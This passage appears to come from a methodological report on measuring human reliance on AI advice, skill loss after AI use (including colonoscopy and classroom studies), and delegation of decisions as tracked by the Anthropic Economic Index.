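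The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of +0.63. The rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment give about 0.62 and −1.14, though they include people who already agreed with the chatbot. Neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong, but participants in the Berger study mostly rejected advice, while those in Shaw and Nave's experiment mostly accepted it.

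Which tendency is better depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have gained a great deal by accepting more advice, even without getting better at judging it. A person can get an RSR of 100% by ignoring the AI altogether, so an RSR of 80% doesn't show that someone is judging the advice well.

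The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Each difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20%.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people seem to have followed the AI slightly more whether or not it was right, rather than judging its advice better. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

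Raees and Papangelis also describe gaps that matter for a baseline. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people, mostly crowd workers, often for tasks outside their knowledge. Most studies measured one-off encounters, so there is little evidence on how reliance changes as people get used to a system. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, but much of what people ask a chatbot, such as how to word a difficult email, does not.

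### Planting errors

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary use how people respond to wrong answers, because they seldom know which answers were wrong. In a planted-error test, researchers show people AI answers containing mistakes the researchers already know about. Hümmer and colleagues recommend something similar for future work, because their own study relied on participants' reports that they could verify a solution.

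Every wave has to use a fixed advisor that makes the same errors. If researchers used whatever errors current chatbots made, the errors that are easy to spot would disappear as models improved. People would accept a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their judgment hadn't changed.

Real mistakes by 2026 models are better test material than invented ones because people face them in practice. But they may cluster on questions that people can't answer either. A mix of real and invented mistakes would probably work best, along with a record of each one's origin, its severity, and how many people spot it when told to look for a mistake.

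The share of wrong answers also matters. If half are wrong, people may notice and become suspicious of all the answers, especially if they get feedback. If 5% are wrong, someone who reads 40 answers sees only two errors. With 1,000 participants, that still gives 2,000 judgments of wrong answers, enough to estimate how often the group accepts them to within about 2 points. But two errors per person are too few to learn much about any individual. Even with five, the standard error for someone who accepts 70% of them is about 20 points. A panel study that tracks individuals would need perhaps 20 or more errors per person, spread over several sessions.

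Deliberately giving people false information also needs an ethical justification. Hümmer and colleagues did not need formal ethics approval, because their mathematics problems posed minimal risk and their institution had no ethics board. False medical advice is riskier, so participants should judge an invented patient's symptoms rather than their own, and researchers should correct every error before the session ends, in case someone remembers the advice and acts on it later.

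Participants should also know beforehand that some answers may be wrong. This is true of any chatbot, so telling them reveals little about the study, but it may still make them more careful than they would be at home. The warning should have the same wording in every wave. A random half of participants could get a more explicit warning, which would show how much warnings affect the result.

When researchers correct the planted errors after a study, panel members learn that errors were planted and will probably look for them next time. Researchers can estimate this effect by including some newcomers in each wave and comparing them with returning members.

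Planting errors in real work would be more realistic. A hospital could add a few wrong suggestions to its diagnostic assistant's output and count how many its doctors caught. But an error a doctor missed could reach a patient, so this would be defensible only if someone else stopped every planted error before anyone acted on it.

### When errors become rare or too hard to spot

As AI improves, a careful person can reasonably accept answers they would once have rejected. Suppose 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones look odd. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 100 answers include 8 odd-looking wrong ones and 8 odd-looking right ones, so an odd-looking answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, 1,000 answers include 4 odd-looking wrong ones and 99 odd-looking right ones. An odd-looking answer is then wrong about 4% of the time, and someone who can't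 check it should usually accept it.

People in 2034 may therefore accept more planted errors than people in 2026 because they have correctly learned that AI is seldom wrong. In that case, c would fall while d′ stayed about the same. A fall in d′ would suggest that people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers should also ask people how many of 1,000 answers they expect to be wrong, because percentages are too coarse when the AI's actual accuracy is near 99%.

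Small numbers of errors also distort d′ itself. If someone accepts every error, the formula gives minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. Someone who accepts all 5 errors then has an acceptance rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%, and someone who accepts all 20 has a rate of 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98%. If both also accept 90% of right answers, d′ is about −0.1 for the first and −0.7 for the second, though they behaved identically, so the number of errors has to stay the same from wave to wave.

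Some errors are too hard for people to detect. If a chatbot gives a slightly wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug, most patients can't tell, and a d′ near zero would show only that the question was too hard for them. A study should let them look the dose up or call a pharmacist, as they could outside the study, because someone who can't judge an answer but knows when to check it is using the chatbot sensibly.

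Researchers can also test what people know without AI, to separate those who couldn't have caught an error from those who didn't try. Asking the same question first would give participants an answer to defend, so a different question that needs the same knowledge is better. Suppose 70 of 100 people accept a chatbot's planted error about headaches, and 40 of those 70 answer the matching question correctly on their own. Those 40 probably knew enough to reject the error, while the other 30 probably didn't.

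## Measuring skill without AI

A matching question can show that someone knew too little to catch a chatbot's error, but not why they knew so little. People may do badly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or no longer try very hard. The difference matters because people who aren't trying can start again right away, while a generation that never learned to judge symptoms would need to be taught from the beginning.

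### Three causes of the same score

Suppose the woman with the headache, her son and a neighbour each judge ten written cases in 2034 without AI, and each gets four right. The woman would have got seven in 2026. Her son grew up asking a chatbot and has never been able to get more than four. The neighbour could still get seven, but he now finds it a chore to think cases through, so he guesses the last few.

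| Cause of the low score | Unaided score in 2026 | Score in 2034 if right answers earn money | After practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | High | Still low | Recovers quickly |
| Skill never learned | Low | Still low | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Less effort | High | Rises at once | Little to relearn |

These are only tendencies, and one person can combine all three. The 2026 score is the best evidence for distinguishing the woman from her son. The speed of recovery is a useful check because people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, but a quick recovery could also mean the person learns fast.

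For children too young to have a 2026 score, researchers can use the scores of that year's fifteen-year-olds as the baseline, or randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. To show that AI contributed to a low score, they also need a comparison group.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four centres began using software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres were in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

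Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without AI from two periods, about three months before the software arrived and three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place, so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

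Doctors with that much experience had certainly learned the skill, so if AI caused the low score, they must have either lost skill or made less effort. The researchers lean towards effort, suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk called the drop "a genuine change in behavior", a more cautious description than "deskilling".

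### What else could explain the fall

The doctors were much busier in the second period, when the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which would have helped to show whether they did.

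The mix of patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should raise it. After adjustment for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and patients from a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture.

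*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also mentions the season and trends over time as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose a short window, arguing that such experienced doctors would hardly change within a few months for other reasons. That is reasonable for the doctors' skill, but their patients or workload could still have changed. The study also had no group of doctors who went without AI. The trial randomised examinations by date, so every doctor in the second period could have used AI on other days.

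In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Different patients or hurried work would explain why detection was low both with and without AI.

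Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that AI made doctors worse at working without it, so trials that compare doctors' work with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. Both explanations could be partly right, and the difference between examinations with AI and those before its arrival could be due to chance after adjustment. But the low rate with AI makes it more likely that the six-point difference overstates the effect of exposure.

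Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, dropping 12.1 points from 39.7% at one of them. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary period follows an unusually good one.

Other critics accept the fall but question whether it is harmful. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that once software reliably spots polyps, doctors may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters, calling their study hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials.

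The team collected the data between April and October 2022, after both periods had ended, by reading the doctors' written reports. They had not planned this measurement before the software arrived. They could make it afterward only because doctors routinely record what they find in a colonoscopy and the detection rate is a standard measure of quality.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

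| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed reliably between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors. Three of these doctors, who had below-average detection rates, did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

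The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got out of the habit of searching hard, rather than lost the ability. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors did their last phase about two years after starting the trial, on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

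In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their work without it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software.

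*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, gives a less reassuring interpretation. In examinations without AI, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often as in those with it, and found more large adenomas. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths, though this isn't certain because the Japanese study was observational. The result still shows why a baseline should record the severity of what people find or miss, since an overall detection rate could stay level while doctors missed more of the dangerous cases.

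AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that, in a comparison of only six doctors, those who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who trained without it.

### How many examinations a study needs

A researcher who wants to detect another fall from 28.4% to 22.4% can calculate how many examinations each period must contain. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number is:

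(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by luck. The Polish study had slightly too few examinations by this standard, so it had about a 75% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall half as large, to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 examinations per period.

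The formula assumes that every examination is independent, but the same 19 doctors did all of them. Some doctors always find more than others. Among the experienced Norwegians, first-phase rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. These stable differences cancel out if the same doctors do similar shares of the work in both periods, but doctors may change by different amounts, and that variation remains.

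In Poland, detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the fourteen men. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. The result therefore depends heavily on five doctors, whose rates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

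Here m is the number of examinations per doctor in each period, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from individual doctors getting better or worse between periods. With 820 examinations and 19 doctors, m is about 43. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 1.42, and each period would need about 1,160 examinations by 27 doctors. If the same 19 doctors did all the extra work, m would rise too, and each period would need about 1,430 examinations. Recruiting more doctors therefore takes fewer examinations than asking each doctor to do more. Pupils in a class share a teacher, so the same reasoning applies to them.

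### Skills that people never learned

In a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, mathematics students who practised with a chatbot did better in practice but worse in the exam, which they took without it (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, who had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

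One group practised with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4. Another had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had only textbooks and notes. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, gives these results relative to the group without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
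| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Anyone who saw only the practice scores would think both chatbots were excellent teachers. The students were still learning the material, so the lower exam scores probably reflect skill they hadn't acquired rather than skill they had lost. Because the trial was randomised, the researchers could establish this without each student's earlier score.

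Professional programmers showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant running on GPT-4o. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, but the gap given in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not reliably faster at the tasks.

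The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they used the assistant. Twelve mostly had the AI write or fix their code, and these groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and these groups averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

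Neither experiment entirely excludes low effort, because people who have just had AI may not try as hard on a test. A delayed test helps, since a passing slump should be over by then. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without, and researchers asked them to recall a line of their own code:

| Students | Recalled a line accurately, same day | Accurately, 48 hours later | Recalled nothing, same day | Nothing, 48 hours later |
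|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 48% | 45% | 24% | 41% |
| Without AI | 85% | 65% | 4% | 4% |

Two days later, students who had used AI were still worse at recalling their code. On one task, students without AI had worked nearly twice as long, so some of the gap may come from the extra time they spent rather than from AI itself. Fan also describes a trial by Barcaui of 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

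Other experiments found that AI improved unaided skill. Fan reports that in a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Students who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

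AI's effect on learning evidently varies. People seem to learn more when they do the work themselves and AI responds to it, although only some of these studies randomly assigned the kind of help. A baseline that records hours of AI use but not what people asked for would group people whose skills may be improving with people whose skills may be declining.

### Less effort once AI is gone

Using AI can reduce people's effort within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction or reading problems, some with a chatbot that had the answers ready. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems or answer them incorrectly without losing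 money.

| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying the chatbot. The AI group therefore kept more of its weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

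Lost skill is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because a few minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget how to add fractions. The researchers treat skipping as a sign of lower persistence. But even if the people who had used AI could have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). Careless answers, which also reflect low effort, may explain some of the rest. But people without AI had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems themselves and seen corrections, so they may have been better practised.

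Paying a random half of participants for correct answers on the final problems would help separate these explanations. If payment closed the gap, the gap would be due to effort. If a gap remained among people who were clearly trying, practice would be the more likely cause.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints. The 37 people who said they didn't use the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% for the group without access to it. Both of these groups had done much the same work, so the people who chose not to use the AI were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though the short pretest showed no reliable difference. This is a good reason not to treat people who avoid AI as a ready-made comparison group.

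Nobody knows how long the loss of effort lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards.

### Four weeks of checking the news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2026) tested people three times over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points on average with the chatbot's help.

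The published summary emphasises that unaided accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions, a figure based on items people judged right after talking to the chatbot. At the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2. The early measurement is a better test of lasting skill because the later one also reflects tiredness and any effect of the conversation on people's effort. The study is therefore weak evidence of skill loss.

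The researchers point out that people seem to have partly recovered between sessions, which also suggests a short-lived effect. But the study had no group that judged news without AI for four weeks. By the third session, participants may have been bored and hurried through the final items, or those items may have been harder. Only 67 of the 105 people who started remained in the analysis. Still, participants did not reliably improve despite repeated help, which matters if people expect such chatbots to teach them.

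### A baseline test

A baseline test of unaided skill needs a large bank of tasks that stays the same for decades. The tasks could include judging symptoms, finding mistakes in code or checking a news story. People who saw the same tasks in every wave might remember the answers, so researchers should divide the bank into parallel forms, which are sets of different tasks that measure the same skill at the same difficulty.

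The forms will never match exactly, so researchers have to measure the differences now. If one random half of the 2026 sample averages 62% on form A and the other half averages 58% on form B, form B is about four points harder. Someone who scores 62% on A in 2026 and 58% on B in 2034 probably has the same skill as before. This comparison works only if people in 2026 try out the forms meant for later waves. If a form were first written in 2034, lower scores could mean that the form was harder or that people had become less skilled, and researchers couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

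The tasks should also cover routine execution and judgment, since the airline pilots in the simulator still flew well by hand but navigated poorly. Fan recommends including new problems that require the same skill, along with a delayed test. Flaws in the test can also distort the results. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, people worked out quiz answers by comparing questions, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages. In another, programmers without AI lost time on basic Python unrelated to Trio.

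**Supervision.** Some participants use AI even when researchers tell them not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, which gave stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens.

Even a stable amount of cheating would distort the level, and growing amounts could hide a decline completely. Suppose nobody cheats in 2026 and the average is 60%. By 2034, true unaided skill has fallen to 50%, but a quarter of people secretly use AI and score 90%:

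0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60

Something similar may already be happening in education. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, in which supervised test performance fell after ChatGPT's release while unsupervised performance rose. Two programmers can submit equally good work online when only one of them has learned to do it, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. A baseline test should take place in a supervised room if possible, because a screen recording won't show a phone on the desk.

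**Effort.** Participants should take the test at the start of a session, before using any AI that day, and staff should record when each participant last used it. Participants should be free to skip tasks, and the software should log skips and the time spent on each task. A random half of participants should earn money for correct answers, at a rate adjusted for inflation. If unpaid scores fall by 10 points between 2026 and 2034 but paid scores fall by only 4, then roughly 6 of the 10 points reflect a drop in effort that payment would reverse.

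To measure how much skill participants can recover, researchers could have them practise for an hour after the test, without AI but with corrections, and then take another form of the test. Everyone improves with practice, so researchers should compare their gains with those of beginners who start from the same score. If former experts go from 40% to 60% while beginners go from 40% to 45%, the experts have probably kept part of the skill. Another test a week later would show whether the improvement lasted. Only a random subset of participants should get the practice, because it could reverse some of the loss that the panel is supposed to track.

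A general study should also be larger than most of the experiments so far. Fan advises planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because effects in everyday life will probably be smaller than in trials. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups takes about 1,570 people in each, before allowing for clustering or dropout. Some people will refuse to take part once they learn they must work without AI, as programmers did in METR's second trial. Researchers should count these people and collect some information about them, because if a panel gradually loses its heaviest AI users, its results could show stable skills even while those users' skills decline.

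## Measuring which decisions people hand over

A person who can still judge symptoms without AI may have stopped doing so. If the woman with the headache lets an agent decide when she needs a doctor, a skill test won't reveal it, because she might score as well as ever. Researchers also need to record which decisions people leave to AI systems, and how much of each decision.

### Six steps in one decision

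Asking people whether they or the AI made a decision is too crude, since the two often share it. Suppose the woman gives an agent access to her messages and calendar. The agent finds that she has mentioned a headache three days running and suggests a doctor. It then lists three free appointments, picks Tuesday at nine and books it. She reads the confirmation and could still cancel. A researcher can divide this into six steps:

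| Step | In this case | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Getting the headache looked at | Who raised it first |
| Proposing options | Listing three appointments | Whether she considered any others |
| Choosing | Picking Tuesday at nine | Whether she had a preference of her own |
| Acting | Booking | Whether she had to approve it beforehand |
| Checking | Reading the confirmation | What she looked at, and for how long |
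| Reversing | Cancelling | Who can do it, until when and at what cost |

For each of the first five steps, the answer can be the person, the AI, both or nobody.

People are likely to overlook the first two steps when they describe their own decisions. If the agent offers three appointments and the woman picks one, she will truthfully report that she chose. But she may never have learned about a walk-in clinic that the agent left out.

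Many agents ask for permission before they act, which formally leaves the choice with the person. But someone who approves 50 requests in a row, each within a second, probably hasn't read them. Software can log how long people take to respond and how often they refuse. These figures are better evidence than an approval button of whether people are making the choice themselves.

Checking is harder to record because agents can produce more than anyone has time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic is not a typical employer, because it develops these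 agents and has reorganised its work around them, but other companies could end up in the same position.

The question "Did you check it?" needs several possible answers: the person read everything, read a sample, left the checking to another program, or didn't check. If an agent produces 100 documents and two contain a serious error, someone who reads ten at random has about an 81% chance of missing both errors, but can still truthfully say they checked.

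Checking afterwards also helps only if the action can still be reversed. The woman can't unsend a message that offended her sister, and she can cancel an appointment only if she checks before the cancellation deadline.

A person who tells an agent to "handle my medical appointments from now on" may be handing over dozens of later decisions. Someone who gave that instruction in 2026 may have forgotten it by 2031. A baseline should record the date and wording of such instructions and count the decisions an agent makes under them.

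### The decisions missing from the logs

AI companies can count how often their users hand over a whole task, but they can't calculate what share of a person's decisions this represents. They would need to know how many decisions the person makes in total, and they have no record of most of them.

Suppose the woman makes 100 decisions a week that an AI system could help with. These figures are invented:

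| | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions she makes | 100 | 100 |
| Decisions she brings to an AI system | 10 | 40 |
| Decisions she hands over completely | 4 | 12 |
| Handed over, as a share of those she brings | 40% | 30% |
| Handed over, as a share of all | 4% | 12% |

The company's records would show delegation falling by a quarter when it had actually tripled. They would also omit anything she did with other companies' products.

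The number of delegated tasks depends on what a company counts as one task. When Anthropic (2026) studies traffic from its API, each record is one prompt and one response, which may come from the middle of a longer job. Claude Code, its programming agent, splits one job into many such calls. Counting conversations can also understate delegation, because a standing instruction given in one conversation can set off hundreds of later choices.

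A time-use diary could supply part of the denominator. Participants list what they did over a day, in order and with times, and say for each entry whether they used AI. This covers the parts of the day without AI, which logs leave out. However, diaries measure time rather than decisions, so they can miss a decision that takes a few seconds, such as waiting another day before calling a doctor. An agent's background work takes none of the person's time and would probably not appear in the diary. The diary would then miss the most complete forms of delegation, and more of them each year. Asking participants to copy out their agent's history at the end of the day would capture some of this work.

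Researchers can study decisions directly with a decision inventory, a list of perhaps 60 decisions that most adults face, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to answer a difficult message, or which insurance to buy. Participants mark the ones that came up in the past week. For the most recent occasion of each, they say who carried out each of the six steps. The denominator is every decision that came up, including those in which AI played no part.

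The inventory relies on self-report, but it asks about a specific recent event, which people describe better than their general habits. For rare and important decisions, such as changing jobs, the question can cover the past year. The original list of decisions should stay the same in every wave, with new decisions in a separate part. If researchers kept updating the list to match what people currently ask AI, delegation would seem to grow just because the list had changed.

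Researchers shouldn't just add up the answers, because letting AI choose 50 recipes is not comparable to letting it choose a mortgage. It is safer to publish a separate figure for each type of decision and to keep the 2026 weights in any overall average. Otherwise the average would change whenever people cooked more and moved house less, even if they relied on AI just as much for each decision.

### Directive conversations in the Anthropic Economic Index

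The Anthropic Economic Index, a set of reports on how people use Claude, is the longest public series on delegation. An AI model reads a sample of conversations and sorts them into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user mainly reports back on how the task is going. Anthropic groups these two types as automation. It groups the other three as augmentation, in which people learn, refine something together with Claude or ask it to review their work.

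Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of directive conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They suggested that models had improved enough to get things right the first time, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. Three months later the share had fallen to 32%.

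| Conversations from | Directive share | What had changed since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | (first report) |
| August 2025 | 39% | New classifier, web search and research features, broader user base |
| November 2025 | 32% | New classifier, file creation, lasting memory, reusable workflows |
| February 2026 | about 32% (estimate) | More casual users, coding moving to other products |
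| Spring 2026 | None in the main text | Continuous sampling, chat combined with an agent |

Chance explains almost none of these changes. The recent samples contain a million conversations each, so the margin of error on a share of 32% is about a tenth of a percentage point. The changes come from people's behaviour, who was using Claude, or how Anthropic measured the shares.

The measuring instrument changed at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the August conversations, while Sonnet 3.7 classified those from February and March. When Appel and colleagues ran the August data through the older model, automation was 45% instead of 49%. The first report had put automation at 41%. If the classifier used then behaved like Sonnet 3.7, about half of the eight-point rise came from switching models. Appel and colleagues say the directive share still rose significantly under the old classifier,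 and the shift appeared across many kinds of work, so some of the rise was probably real. If the four-point difference between the two models lay entirely in directive conversations, the August directive share would have been 35% under the older one.

For November, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5. It notes that different models can produce different classifications but calls the effects modest. A four-point difference is not very modest next to a seven-point fall. November's automation share, 45%, was the same as the August share under Sonnet 3.7, so little may have changed in those three months except the classifier. Anthropic thinks that new features may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively, and that the August figure exaggerated a slower trend towards automation. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include a run of both models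 on the same November conversations.

The February 2026 figure is an estimate because the text of Anthropic's March report (2026) describes the change in augmentation but doesn't state an overall directive share. Business Data Solutions' summary of that report, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), puts automation at 44%. Subtracting feedback loops, which made up about 12% of conversations among both newer and longer-term users, leaves roughly 32% for directive conversations.

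By then, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Students in many countries were on winter break, and according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had brought in many first-time users. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which the index counts as API traffic. The index switched to a newer list of occupational tasks, which makes it harder to compare what people use Claude for over time, though it shouldn't affect the directive share.

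The loss of coding matters most for measuring delegation, because people hand over more in Claude Code than in chat. In its next report, Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much freedom Claude had to make decisions. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. Half of the chats that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. If people move the tasks they delegate most fully from chat to an agent, the directive share in chat can fall because delegation is increasing.

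That report also replaced the earlier samples, each from about a week, with a system that samples conversations every day and combines ordinary chat with Cowork, an agent that works with files for people who don't program. Daily sampling is better because a one-week sample can easily catch an unusual week. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. But the new figures combine chat and Cowork, so they can't extend a series based on chat alone. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed its last update as 26 June.

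### Directive use and decisions are different things

A conversation can be directive without the user handing over much of a decision. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which is fully directive but leaves Claude little to decide. Conversely, someone may spend 40 messages asking a chatbot what to do about a marriage and then do whatever it recommends, and the index could count that conversation as learning or collaboration.

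The two measures also move separately. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Claude's average autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41, while the automation share fell by one percentage point. Both changes are tiny, and neither shows who chose or checked anything after the conversation. Of the six steps, the directive share mostly describes the middle ones, where Claude and the user divide the work. It shows little about who thought of the goal and almost nothing about who could still reverse the result.

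The API figures need separate treatment for the same reason. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Each API record is a single exchange, so it cannot show back-and-forth even when a person is closely supervising the larger job. Adding these records to the chat series would mix differences in behaviour with differences in how the software stores conversations.

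### When every group delegates more and the total falls

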